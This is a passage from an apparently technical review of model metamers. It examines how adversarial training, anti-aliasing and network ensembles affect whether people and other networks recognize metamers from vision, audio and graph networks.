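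| Perturbation during training | Network | Compared with standard training | Compared with random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, L2, *ε* = 1 | CochCNN9 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Waveform, L-infinity, *ε* = 0.002 | CochCNN9 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Waveform, L2, *ε* = 0.5 | CochResNet50 | 0.34 | no matched control |
| Waveform, L2, *ε* = 1 | CochResNet50 | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| Waveform, L-infinity, *ε* = 0.002 | CochResNet50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
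| Cochleagram, L2, *ε* = 0.5 | CochCNN9 | 0.90 | no matched control |
| Cochleagram, L2, *ε* = 1 | CochCNN9 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cochleagram, L2, *ε* = 0.5 | CochResNet50 | 0.84 | no matched control |
| Cochleagram, L2, *ε* = 1 | CochResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Perturbing the waveform worked well for CochCNN9 but much less well for CochResNet50. The gain over standard training was not significant in one case, CochResNet50 with L2 perturbations of size 1 (*P* = 0.59). That network's metamers were still more recognizable than those of the network trained on random perturbations of the same size, but this doesn't show a benefit by itself, because random perturbations might have made metamers slightly less recognizable than standard training did.

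Overly small perturbations probably didn't cause the failure. A two-second clip at 20,000 samples per second has 40,000 values, so an L2 perturbation of size 1 changes each by 0.005 if spread evenly. The L-infinity version produced a gain even though it limited the change to any value to 0.002. The L2 version with perturbations half the size also produced a gain. Adversarial training at either location made the networks more robust, so this network became more robust without a detectable improvement in its metamers.

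Adversarial training with cochleagram perturbations made metamers much more recognizable for both networks. With L2 perturbations of size 1, it improved recognition more than training with waveform perturbations did, with effect sizes (partial eta squared) of 0.40 for CochCNN9 and 0.78 for CochResNet50. Random perturbations of the cochleagram did not have the same effect.

One reason the location of the perturbations might matter is that training on cochleagrams can include changes that training on waveforms cannot. The filters that produce a cochleagram overlap, so one sound affects several neighbouring channels together. There may be no sound wave that changes one channel and leaves its neighbours alone, but a perturbation applied directly to the cochleagram can do this. The learned stages receive only cochleagrams, so training on these changes may prevent them from relying on fragile patterns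 that waveform perturbations never disturb.

Another possible reason is how each method measures the size of a perturbation. A limit on the waveform weights changes to all samples equally, whether or not the ear is sensitive to them. A limit on the cochleagram applies after filters modelled on the ear have separated the sound by frequency, so it may correspond better to what people notice. Feather and colleagues did not test either explanation. The comparison also does not fully separate the effect of where the perturbation is applied from the effect of its size, because a distance of 1 in the waveform and a distance of 1 in the cochleagram are different amounts of change. Still, both cochleagram sizes worked well, while none of the three waveform settings brought a comparable gain in CochResNet50.

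Many late-stage metamers remained unrecognizable even after the more successful form of training.

### Metamers away from the centre of gaze

In the recognition tests, people looked straight at the images. A metamer that looks obviously wrong when viewed directly might still match the original in peripheral vision, which loses much of the information about how features are arranged. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) tested whether adversarially trained networks discard the same kind of information as peripheral vision.

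They used the standard and adversarially trained ResNet50 networks of Engstrom and colleagues. For each network, they made metamers of about 900 photographs by matching the second-to-last layer, starting from two different samples of noise per photograph. For comparison, they also made "texforms", images from the texture model that Freeman and Simoncelli built to explain peripheral vision. They chose the texture model's settings so that the texforms were about as distorted as the adversarially trained network's metamers, according to an automatic measure of image quality.

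Twelve students completed two tasks while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. In one, they saw three images in succession in their peripheral vision, each for 100 milliseconds, and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it. Guessing would give the right answer a third of the time in the first task and half the time in the second. Both tasks test whether people can tell images apart, which is closer to the classical test for metamers than naming an object is.

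The students could tell the standard network's metamers from the photographs almost perfectly at every distance from the centre of gaze. They could also tell the adversarially trained network's metamers apart from the photographs near the centre, but their accuracy fell as the images moved outwards. Slightly beyond 30 degrees, or about 29 centimetres to the side on a screen 50 centimetres away, they performed at chance on these metamers in both tasks, so the metamers were also human metamers of the photographs there.

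When the students compared two metamers of the same photograph, they performed near chance for the standard network at every distance. As with the synthesized scenes that Wallis and colleagues studied, testing whether the model matches human perception requires comparing a metamer with the original photograph, so this result does not count in the network's favor.

Accuracy for the texforms fell with distance much as it did for the adversarially trained network's metamers. Harrington and Deza conclude that adversarial training produces a representation similar to that in peripheral vision. They point out that people don't learn from calculated worst-case perturbations of what they see, and suggest that peripheral vision might have a similar effect. As people look around, they see the same object sharply at the centre of gaze and as a texture-like jumble away from it. Learning to treat the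 two as the same object could make recognition more robust.

The experiment fits this idea but is weak evidence for it. Peripheral vision loses many kinds of detail, so many moderately distorted images would become harder to tell from the original when shown farther from the center of gaze. The texforms and metamers were also designed to be equally distorted, which makes similar results more likely even if the two models discard different information. Harrington and Deza found that the metamers differed slightly more from the photographs pixel by pixel, though the two sets scored about equally on an image-quality measure that tolerates changes in texture. A stronger test would compare both sets with equally distorted images that no model of peripheral vision would produce.

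## Does greater robustness mean more recognizable metamers?

The evidence so far suggests only a loose link between robustness and recognizable metamers. Adversarial robustness is how well a network keeps its accuracy when someone changes its inputs, within a fixed size limit, to mislead it. Adversarially trained networks are more robust than other networks, and their metamers are usually easier to recognize. But among adversarially trained networks, the most robust ones do not clearly have the most recognizable metamers. Two networks that are about equally robust can also differ greatly in how recognizable their metamers are.

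### Correlations across networks

Feather and colleagues gave each vision network a robustness score. They averaged its accuracy under two attacks, one with L2 perturbations of size 3 and one with L-infinity perturbations of size 4/255. They divided this average by the network's accuracy on natural images, so that a network would not score well merely for being a better classifier. A network with 60 percent accuracy on natural images and an average of 27 percent under the two attacks would score 0.45.

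They compared these scores with how often people recognized metamers from each network's final stage. The rank correlation (*ρ*) was 0.73 across 26 vision networks (*P* < 0.001) and 0.63 (*P* = 0.004) across 17 audio networks, which they attacked by perturbing the waveform. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the networks in the same order and averages 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

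Both correlations come mostly from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest, which can produce a high correlation by itself. Nine of the 17 audio networks had adversarial training. If those nine took the top nine places on both robustness and metamer recognizability, but the order within each group was random, the rank correlation would still average 0.75. For the vision networks, where only five of the 26 had adversarial training, the same calculation gives about 0.47, so some of the observed 0.73 may come from differences within the groups or from chance.

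Feather and colleagues saw no obvious relation between robustness and metamer recognizability among the adversarially trained audio networks alone. For vision, they ran a larger test with 25 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks. These networks varied considerably in both robustness and metamer recognizability, but the correlation was only 0.31 and not significant (*P* = 0.099). Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, but that robustness itself does not drive the effect.

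This correlation is weak support for the second half of that conclusion, because 25 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation. For a correlation of 0.31 in a sample of this size, the Fisher transformation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample this small would fail to reach significance about one time in four. The networks also came from a public collection, not a controlled series, so other differences between them could have hidden a relation. The result does count against a link so tight that ranking networks by robustness could replace the experiment with people.

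### Two robust networks with different metamers

Better evidence comes from two versions of AlexNet that are robust because of their architecture rather than adversarial training. One, LowpassAlexNet, has extra operations that reduce aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely to capture its fine detail.

Most vision networks shrink the image as it passes through them, for instance by keeping only every second value in each direction. According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples can represent a pattern faithfully only if there are more than two samples for each cycle of its finest detail. Any finer detail shows up as a coarser pattern that wasn't in the original. Engineers can prevent this by using a low-pass filter to blur away the finest detail before they discard any samples.

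The following made-up example uses a row of six pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One method keeps every second pixel. The other first averages each pair of neighbours, which is a crude low-pass filter.

| Row | Every second pixel | Average of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| White: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Stripes: (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Stripes moved one pixel: (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
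| Grey: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

Without the filter, the stripes are a metamer of plain white, and moving them by one pixel makes them a metamer of plain black. With the filter, they are a metamer of grey in either position. The filter changes what the system discards but not how much, since both methods reduce six numbers to three. The new invariance is closer to a human one, because fine stripes seen from far enough away blur into grey.

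The same thing happens with sound. At 10,000 samples per second, a tone of 7,000 cycles per second can give the same samples as a tone of 3,000. A network that receives only those samples cannot tell the two tones apart, though a listener easily could.

The other network, VOneAlexNet, begins with a fixed block modelled on V1, the first area of the visual cortex. The block contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes of a particular size and orientation, and adds random noise to its responses during training. Earlier work had shown that such a block makes networks more robust to adversarial examples. It was not obvious in advance whether either change would make metamers more recognizable.

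Feather and colleagues attacked both networks with perturbations of several types and sizes as they sorted images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two networks did not differ significantly under any type of attack, and both did better than the standard AlexNet. They were also similarly resistant to "fooling images", which are meaningless to people but which a network labels with confidence, and to slightly altered pictures whose activations match those of a picture from another class.

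Twenty people then tried to recognize the metamers and did much better on those from LowpassAlexNet. The difference was consistent from person to person (partial eta squared 0.79). Reducing aliasing improved recognition a great deal at intermediate stages but very little at the final ones.

Feather and colleagues found no difference in robustness between the two networks, but they tested each on five random samples of 1,024 images, so they could have missed a small one. Even so, if robustness determined recognizability, a difference that small should not go with such a large gap in how well people recognize the metamers. LowpassAlexNet was also clearly more robust than the standard AlexNet, yet its final-stage metamers were hardly any easier to recognize.

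An earlier experiment on hearing gave a similar result. In 2019, Feather and colleagues changed the architecture of audio networks to reduce aliasing from pooling, the operation that combines neighbouring values and shrinks the representation. People then recognized more of the metamers, but those from the deepest layers remained unrecognizable. Aliasing therefore seems to explain some of the invariances that people don't share, mainly those in the middle of a network, while those in the late layers must have another source. The correlations across networks were based on metamers from the final stage for vision and from the last convolutional stage or block for hearing, so they would reflect little of any improvement confined to earlier stages.

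### Robustness to unfamiliar kinds of image

Networks also tend to do worse than people on images unlike those in their training data, such as line drawings, silhouettes, or photographs with only the fine detail left in. Researchers call resistance to this problem out-of-distribution robustness. It differs from adversarial robustness, which is resistance to images chosen to exploit a particular network's weaknesses. Training on much larger datasets improves out-of-distribution robustness.

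Feather and colleagues measured the robustness of 26 vision networks with two benchmarks and compared the scores with how recognizable the networks' final-stage metamers were. One benchmark was ImageNet-C, which consists of photographs with common kinds of corruption. The other was a set of image types that Geirhos and colleagues assembled in 2021. The correlation between robustness and recognizability was −0.16 (*P* = 0.227) for ImageNet-C and −0.17 (*P* = 0.215) for the Geirhos set.

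These negative results are firmer than the one for adversarial robustness. The same approximation gives an interval from about −0.5 to 0.2 in both cases, which makes even a moderate positive relation unlikely. Several of the 26 networks had been trained on very large datasets, but people still recognized few of their late-stage metamers. A network can learn to group a silhouette of a bear with a photograph of a bear and still group some noise patterns with them.

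### How the two properties separate

A network can be robust without having recognizable metamers, and the reverse. Two made-up networks show how.

Suppose a stimulus is a pair of numbers, (*x*₁, *x*₂), and people classify it by the sign of *x*₁ alone. The reference stimulus is (1, 0), which people call positive. Network A keeps only the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ and classifies by its sign. Network B has a stage that keeps both numbers but then classifies by the sign of *x*₁ + 100*x*₂.

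| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the matched stage | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
| Score for (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of small changes | no change of size 0.1 alters the answer | a change of −0.05 in *x*₂ lowers the score to −4 and flips the answer |
| Metamers of (1, 0) | every pair that adds up to 1, such as (−5, 6) | only (1, 0) itself |

Network A is robust at the reference. The worst change of size 0.1 lowers its score from 1 to about 0.86 in the L2 norm, or to 0.8 in the L-infinity norm. But it fails the metamer test badly, because people call its metamer (−5, 6) negative. The metamer is about 8.5 units from the reference, or 85 times the perturbation size, so no attack limited to 0.1 would come near it.

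Network B passes the metamer test at the stage that keeps both numbers, but a tiny change that people ignore still flips its answer. If the experimenter matched the final score instead, (−99, 1) would be a metamer and network B would fail the test. A network can therefore have perfectly recognizable metamers at one stage and use the same information badly at the next.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) makes this point more generally for linear classifiers, which multiply the input by a matrix. Robustness depends on the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change to the input. Invariance depends on the smallest singular value and on the null space, the set of changes to the input that don't affect the output. In general, the largest singular value doesn't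 determine the smallest one or the null space. For example, network A's matrix stretches a change by a factor of at most √2, but the network's output stays the same when one input number rises and the other falls by the same amount.

They also show that one fault can look different depending on where an attack starts. In a synthetic task with 500 dimensions, a classifier decides whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3. Their classifier ignores ten of the dimensions and still gets nearly 100 percent of ordinary test points right. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ten ignored coordinates, and the classifier's output stays the same. The attacker can also start with a point on the outer sphere and keep it there while shifting more of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly places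 it on the inner sphere. The first attack exposes an unwanted invariance and the second an unwanted sensitivity, so someone who tried only one would find no fault with the classifier on one of the two spheres.

### Can robustness create unwanted invariance?

So far, robustness and metamer recognizability look like separate properties. Jacobsen and colleagues go further, claiming that training a network to resist perturbations can create invariances that people lack.

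Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already found such invariances in standard networks. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The first 1,000 numbers are scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the network classifies the image using only those. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked much like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

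They called this "metameric sampling", and the images are model metamers of the network's last stage. Because the network is exactly reversible, a poor match can't explain the result. The network was also a competitive classifier, with an error rate of 29.5 percent on ImageNet against 30.4 percent for a standard 18-layer residual network. They found the same problem in a standard 152-layer network by searching with gradient descent.

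Jacobsen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class but not for using all the evidence available. If brown fur is enough to identify the bears in the training set, also using their outline barely improves the loss. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make that impossible, so that everything relevant to the class has to go into the scores.

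The 2019 paper adds the claim about robustness and starts with an extreme case. A classifier that gives every image the same answer is perfectly robust, since no perturbation can change that answer, but its output is invariant to everything. A more realistic case is a classifier for MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, that first turns each pixel fully black or fully white, with the threshold at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this barely reduces accuracy, and even large L-infinity perturbations rarely push a pixel across the threshold. But if a stroke of brightness 0.49 turns a 1 into a 4, people see a 4, while the network receives the same black and white image as before.

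Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain when training will cause this. It depends on *ε**, the size of the smallest change to an image that would make people put it in another class. If the perturbation size *ε* used in training is larger than *ε**, the network is trained to keep the original label for some images that people would now label differently. A network that learns to do this misclassifies those images. If *ε* is smaller than *ε**, this conflict does not arise, but the network may still be fooled by larger changes that people would consider harmless.

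No single *ε* avoids both problems, because the pixel distance between two images does not match how different they look to people. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple by making a change with an L2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. They also prove that finding a distance that always matches human judgments of which images belong together is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with such a distance one could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

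The experiment tested the claim on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program looked for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it, within a set limit. Forty people then labelled the results. When the program could change each pixel by up to 0.3, people's answers changed for 21 percent of the images. With a limit of 0.4, they changed for 37 percent. A version that altered only a few pixels, typically 25 of 784, changed people's answers for 55 percent. For the images that changed people's answers, the table gives the share on which a network chose the same new digit as people did.

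| Network | A few pixels changed | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Every pixel by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity, *ε* = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2, *ε* = 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column, and it also agreed with them more often than three networks with other defences did. The researchers then trained a series of networks with different values of *ε*, and agreement with people fell as *ε* rose. Another network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label for at least 87 percent of test images under any change to the pixels within a limit of 0.4. The guarantee held, but the network agreed with people on only 12 percent of the 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand within that limit.

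The samples are small, and the 33 percent in the table is seven images out of 21. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues used one that agreed with people on 54 percent of the images with a few changed pixels and on none of the others, so it did no better than some of the robust networks. The decline with increasing *ε* is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a single undefended network.

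A network can learn an invariance this damaging and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is possible because tidy datasets contain shortcuts that are too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 even after every pixel has changed by up to 0.4, but people don't judge by the amount of ink. When the researchers also shifted and rotated the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

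### How this fits the metamer results

Adversarial training usually made metamers easier to recognize, even though robustness can produce unwanted invariance, which should make them harder to recognize. The two findings are compatible, partly because the perturbations were of very different sizes. An L-infinity limit of 0.4 lets every pixel change by 40 percent of the range from black to white. The largest L-infinity limit for the five vision networks in the recognition experiments was 8/255, or about 3 percent. Their L2 limit was 3, less than a sixth of the change that turned the goldfinch into a pineapple, if the images were of similar size. Perturbations this small will seldom change what people see in a photograph, so the training rarely has to teach the network to ignore anything important.

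The experiments also tested different parts of the network. Tramèr and colleagues looked only at the final answer, and two images that share an answer need not be metamers. They note that their argument does not extend to the feature layers, where Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite effect.

Their images also had to look like another digit, because they excluded any image that people could not label. Most unrecognizable metamers look like noise, so they would have been excluded. A network could become worse at distinguishing a 3 from a slightly altered 3 that people read as a 5, even as it stopped treating noise as a bear.

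The argument raises the possibility that more robustness makes metamers more recognizable only up to a point. As the perturbation size grows, adversarial training might first remove fragile patterns that people don't use and later remove details that they need. Recognizability would then rise and fall, so its correlation with robustness across many networks could be weak even if robustness mattered. One audio result fits this pattern. For CochResNet50 with waveform perturbations, the smaller L2 size helped and the larger one had no detectable effect. But the larger size worked well in the other audio comparisons. A proper test would train one architecture at many perturbation sizes, with everything else the same, and have people try to recognize the metamers from each version.

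## Do other networks recognize a model's metamers?

Other networks usually misclassify metamers from the late stages of a standard network, even though they classify natural images or sounds well. They tend to fail on metamers from the same stages as people do. This suggests that much of what makes a metamer unrecognizable is specific to the network it was generated from. It also helps clarify what adversarial training changes.

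### The transfer test

If two networks had the same invariances, every metamer of one would be a metamer of the other, and the other would give it the same label as the reference stimulus. To test this, an experimenter makes metamers from one network, the generating network, and has other networks, the recognizing networks, classify them. If a recognizing network labels the reference "bear" and the metamer "clock", it has responded to a difference that the generating network ignores.

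Feather and colleagues first tested this in 2019. They compared three image architectures with one another, and audio networks trained on different tasks. They also compared copies of one architecture trained from different random starting weights, which can differ only because of randomness in training. Other networks became worse at recognizing metamers from deeper layers, at roughly the depth where people also stopped recognizing them.

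For the 2023 version, Feather and colleagues reused the stimuli from their experiments with people. Most of the vision networks classify images into the 1,000 narrow classes of ImageNet, and 231 of those classes belong to the 16 categories that people chose from. The researchers found which of the 231 classes the network assigned the highest probability and counted that class's category as its answer. For the audio networks, the answer was a word, as it had been for listeners.

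The researchers generated metamers from every network and averaged accuracy over all the other networks that take the same kind of input. They left out the generating network because the search ensures that it recognizes its own metamers. For the standard ResNet50, the average covers 28 other vision networks, about ten of which were versions of ResNet50 trained in other ways. The average shows whether metamers transfer in general, though it can hide one or two networks that do well.

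The other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet50. They did about as badly on metamers from three self-supervised versions, which learned without category labels by representing different crops of the same photograph similarly. Training with labels therefore does not explain this failure.

Other networks recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. They also recognized more of the metamers from LowpassAlexNet, the network with reduced aliasing, though mainly those from its intermediate stages. The table gives the main comparisons.

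| Generating network | Its metamers transferred better than those of | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | standard ResNet50 | < 0.0001 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | self-supervised ResNet50 | < 0.0001 |
| LowpassAlexNet | standard AlexNet | < 0.0001 |
| LowpassAlexNet | VOneAlexNet | < 0.0001 |
| CochResNet50, cochleagram perturbations | standard CochResNet50 | < 0.001 |
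| CochResNet50, waveform perturbations | standard CochResNet50 | 0.011 |

The researchers got these values by shuffling the labels of the generating networks 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data gave a difference as large as the real one. The values show that the differences are reliable but don't measure their size. The test also pools all the stages of a network, so the evidence that LowpassAlexNet improved mainly at intermediate stages comes from the accuracy at each stage instead.

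The transfer test thus picks up the same difference between LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet as the recognition experiment did, without using people at all.

### Why sounds transfer better than images

Metamers from the standard CochResNet50 transferred better than those from the standard ResNet50. Feather and colleagues suggest that this may be because all their audio networks begin with the same fixed model of the ear, which converts sound into a cochleagram. All of these networks are therefore invariant to any change in the sound wave that leaves the cochleagram unchanged, so such a change can't prevent a metamer from transferring. The vision networks have no comparable shared stage, and all except a few, such as VOneAlexNet, learn their first filters from data.

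The audio networks were also more alike in other ways, which could contribute to the difference. All 17 learned to recognize words, and they used only two architectures. The vision networks included many more architectures, several training methods and some much larger training sets. If similar networks develop similar invariances, metamers would transfer better among the audio networks even without the cochleagram. Separating the two explanations would require comparing networks that differ only in their first stage.

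### Networks and people fail on the same metamers

Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognize the metamers generated from a network stage more often when other networks did too. This correlation, the most important result of the transfer test, was strong across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of audio networks.

Part of this correlation is expected, because almost any competent observer recognizes early-stage metamers and fails on most late-stage ones. Two observers with nothing else in common would still show a strong correlation across the full range of stages. The 219 stages also provide less evidence than 219 unrelated measurements would, because they come in groups from the same network.

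People and other networks also agree when depth stays the same, and this agreement is more telling because depth alone would not produce it. Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier for both to recognize. Reducing aliasing made metamers from intermediate stages easier for both to recognize, but had little effect for either at the end of the network.

Because of this agreement, Feather and colleagues propose using other networks to screen a new network for metamers that people are unlikely to recognize. Existing networks can classify thousands of images in minutes, whereas experiments with people are slow and expensive.

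### Idiosyncratic invariances

Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have idiosyncratic invariances, which neither other networks nor people share. Josh McDermott, one of the researchers, said in the McGovern Institute's news article *Study* (2023) that a network has learned to ignore certain dimensions of the stimulus and that "it's model-specific".

A made-up example shows how networks can agree on every natural stimulus and still have such invariances. Suppose a stimulus consists of three numbers that are always equal in nature, with (1, 1, 1) for a bear and (−1, −1, −1) for a clock. Network A keeps only the first number, B only the second, and C only the third. Each answers "bear" if its number is positive and "clock" if it is negative. People add all three numbers and use the sign of the total.

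| Stimulus | Network A | Network B | Network C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural bear: (1, 1, 1) | bear | bear | bear | bear |
| Metamer of A: (1, −0.6, −0.7) | bear | clock | clock | clock |
| Metamer of both A and B: (1, 1, −0.7) | bear | bear | clock | bear |

All three networks recognize every natural stimulus, so no test with natural stimuli could distinguish them. But network A ignores the second and third numbers, so its metamers can have any values there. Networks B and C fail to recognize these metamers, and so do people, because they all use information that A discards.

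Real networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale. They have so many weights that many different functions fit the training data, and training arrives at one of them. Feather and colleagues point out that it is therefore unsurprising if networks agree on natural stimuli and disagree elsewhere. They also cite earlier evidence that networks can differ even in which pairs of natural images they represent as similar.

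The example also shows why other networks can predict what people will recognize even if they don't resemble people much. Network B uses only a third of what people use, but it still fails to recognize A's metamer because A discarded something B needs. A low transfer score is therefore better evidence about the generating network than about how closely the recognizing networks resemble people.

### Could both simply be failing on noise?

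A less interesting explanation is that people and networks fail on the same metamers for different reasons. Most late-stage metamers look like noise, and networks often do badly on noisy images that people can still make out. A metamer might contain everything needed to identify a bear, but another network might miss it because of the noise. People might miss it for some other reason, such as having too little time to look.

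Even then, the generating network would have an invariance that the recognizing network lacks, because it treats the metamer and the photograph alike and the other network does not. But the noise explanation makes it unclear which network is wrong. The generating network may have discarded something essential, or the recognizing network may be reacting to speckle that it should ignore. When people can't see the bear either, the generating network is more likely to have discarded too much.

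Feather and colleagues' main argument that these invariances are avoidable rests on experiments that changed only the generating network, by training it adversarially or reducing its aliasing. Other networks then recognized its metamers better, even though the search and the recognizing networks stayed the same. So these networks can recognize images that a search built from noise, and their failures depend on the network used to generate the metamers.

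That argument doesn't fully exclude the noise explanation, because metamers from adversarially trained networks also look less noisy, so an observer that only had trouble with noise would recognize them more often too. The experiment with a smoothness regularizer helps a little, since smoothing did not make standard AlexNet's metamers as recognizable as those of the adversarially trained network. But that experiment tested people, who cope with noise better than networks do. A more direct control would add noise to natural photographs until they were as noisy as the metamers, then test both people and networks on them. If the networks recognized the noisy photographs but not the metamers, noise could not be the reason.

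### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training might have made metamers more recognizable to people by removing invariances that only the standard network had. Or it might have replaced those invariances with new ones that happened to impair human recognition less but were still unusual among networks. In that case, other networks should have found the metamers no easier to recognize than before.

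Other networks recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily, so Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances. In the made-up example, this would be like training network A to keep the second number as well as the first. Both network B and people would then recognize A's metamers.

However, the transfer test measures only the net change in idiosyncratic invariances. Average accuracy would still rise if adversarial training removed many of them and added a few. Some of the improvement could also come from invariances that adversarially trained networks share only with each other. Five of the vision networks were adversarially trained, so when one of them generated the metamers, four of the roughly 28 recognizing networks were also adversarially trained. Those four could raise average accuracy by at most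 about 14 percentage points, if they went from recognizing none of the metamers to recognizing all of them. Reporting results separately for recognizing networks with and without adversarial training would show how much of the improvement comes from these shared invariances.

### Matching several networks at once

If metamers are hard to recognize because of invariances idiosyncratic to one network, matching several networks at once should make them more recognizable. Such a metamer can differ from the original stimulus only in ways that don't affect any of the networks' representations. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using images from the same 16 categories.

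Lukas and colleagues start their search from a nearly uniform grey image. The search cycles through the networks, taking ten steps at a time to reduce the mismatch with each, for 40,000 steps in all. The step size shrinks from 1.0 to 0.005, so that late in the search the steps for different networks no longer move the image far in different directions. They measure the mismatch with the same normalized distance that Feather and colleagues used, and match layers at 20, 50 and 80 percent of each network's depth, which they call early, middle and late.

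The researchers compared convolutional networks with transformers, which split an image into patches and let each patch use information from every other patch. They used a standard set and a robust set of each type, and nearly all the robust networks were adversarially trained. They then had each metamer classified by about 25 networks that had not been used to generate it.

| Networks matched | Appearance of late-stage metamers | Recognition by other networks |
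|---|---|---|
| One network (VGG19 or ViT-B) | unrecognizable | poor |
| Four standard convolutional networks | recognizable, with some noise | good |
| Three robust convolutional networks | natural, with a checkerboard pattern in light areas | good |
| Four standard transformers | unrecognizable | poor |
| Four robust transformers | natural | poor |

The prediction held for convolutional networks. Matching four standard networks, none of them adversarially trained, produced late-stage metamers that looked like the reference and that other networks recognized. But matching four standard transformers was not much better than matching a single network. This suggests that transformers share invariances that other networks lack, or that the search for metamers works poorly on them.

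There were no human participants. The entries on appearance rest on the researchers' own inspection and on nine automatic measures of image quality. Some of these measure noise or structure directly, and others use a trained network to estimate how similar or natural an image looks. The claim that metamers from convolutional networks are more "human-like" is therefore plausible but untested.

The recognizing networks are a risky substitute for people here, because in two cases their accuracy did not match how the metamers looked. Metamers from robust transformers looked natural, yet other networks often misclassified them. Early-stage metamers were near-copies of photographs and looked recognizable for every set of networks, yet average accuracy on them was only 48 percent, compared with 55 percent for the middle stage and 42 percent for the late one. Lukas and colleagues note that small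 changes to an image can mislead the classifying networks while people still see clearly what it shows. This is the noise explanation, and it means that poor transfer does not always show that the generating networks discarded something people need.

Another difficulty is that matching more networks also means matching more numbers. In the three-number example, a stimulus that matches both A and B is closer to the natural bear than one that matches A alone, because only one number is left to vary. Metamers of a set of networks might look better for this reason even if the networks had nothing special in common.

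A supplementary experiment comes close to testing this. Lukas and colleagues drew 100 random sets of two to ten networks from a pool of about 30 and made middle-stage metamers of 80 images for each set. Other networks recognized 75 percent of these metamers on average. The researchers then compared sets with and without each network in the pool. The pool included untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet50, which have random weights and so add numbers to match but no learned invariances. Including them made almost no difference to recognition (0.9 and 0.3 percentage points), and including the trained versions made little more (2.2 and 0.8 points).

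Average recognition varied by about 10 points from set to set, and a typical network was in about 20 of the 100 sets, so chance alone could produce differences of up to about 5 points. Only three networks had larger differences, and all three were robust: Swin-B (11.8 points), ViT-B (8.9) and Wide ResNet-50 (8.3). This agrees with Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training improves transfer. But Swin-B and ViT-B are transformers, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that transformers reduce transfer. Transformers may reduce it only in sets that contain no other kind of network.

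### Networks that process graphs

Researchers have also made metamers for graph neural networks, whose inputs are points joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations. Each point has a list of features, and each layer updates a point's representation by mixing in those of its neighbours. To make metamers, *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* keeps the links fixed and changes the features until the first layer's activations match.

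The metamers had very different features from the originals. The cosine similarity between two sets of features is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Here it ranged from 0.02 to 0.46 across six architectures and five datasets. The networks still gave at least 82 percent of the points the same label as before. When the researchers changed the links instead, they failed to find metamers, because about a fifth of the labels changed even when the graph was almost identical to the original.

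They compared architectures using a different test from the one for images and sounds. They retrained each network on the metamers of every other network and then tested it on the original data. Accuracy was between 71 and 78 percent in every case, compared with 76 to 78 percent after ordinary training, though the paper describes the drops as dramatic. The metamers evidently contained enough information for other architectures to learn the task. Some of that information could come from the links, which the metamers share with the original graph and which mostly join points of the same class in the dataset used for this test.

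People can't tell what a list of several hundred features depicts, so cosine similarity replaces human judgment. A low value shows that a network ignores large changes to its input, but it can't show whether a person would, or should, ignore them too.

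## How much depends on which metamers are generated?

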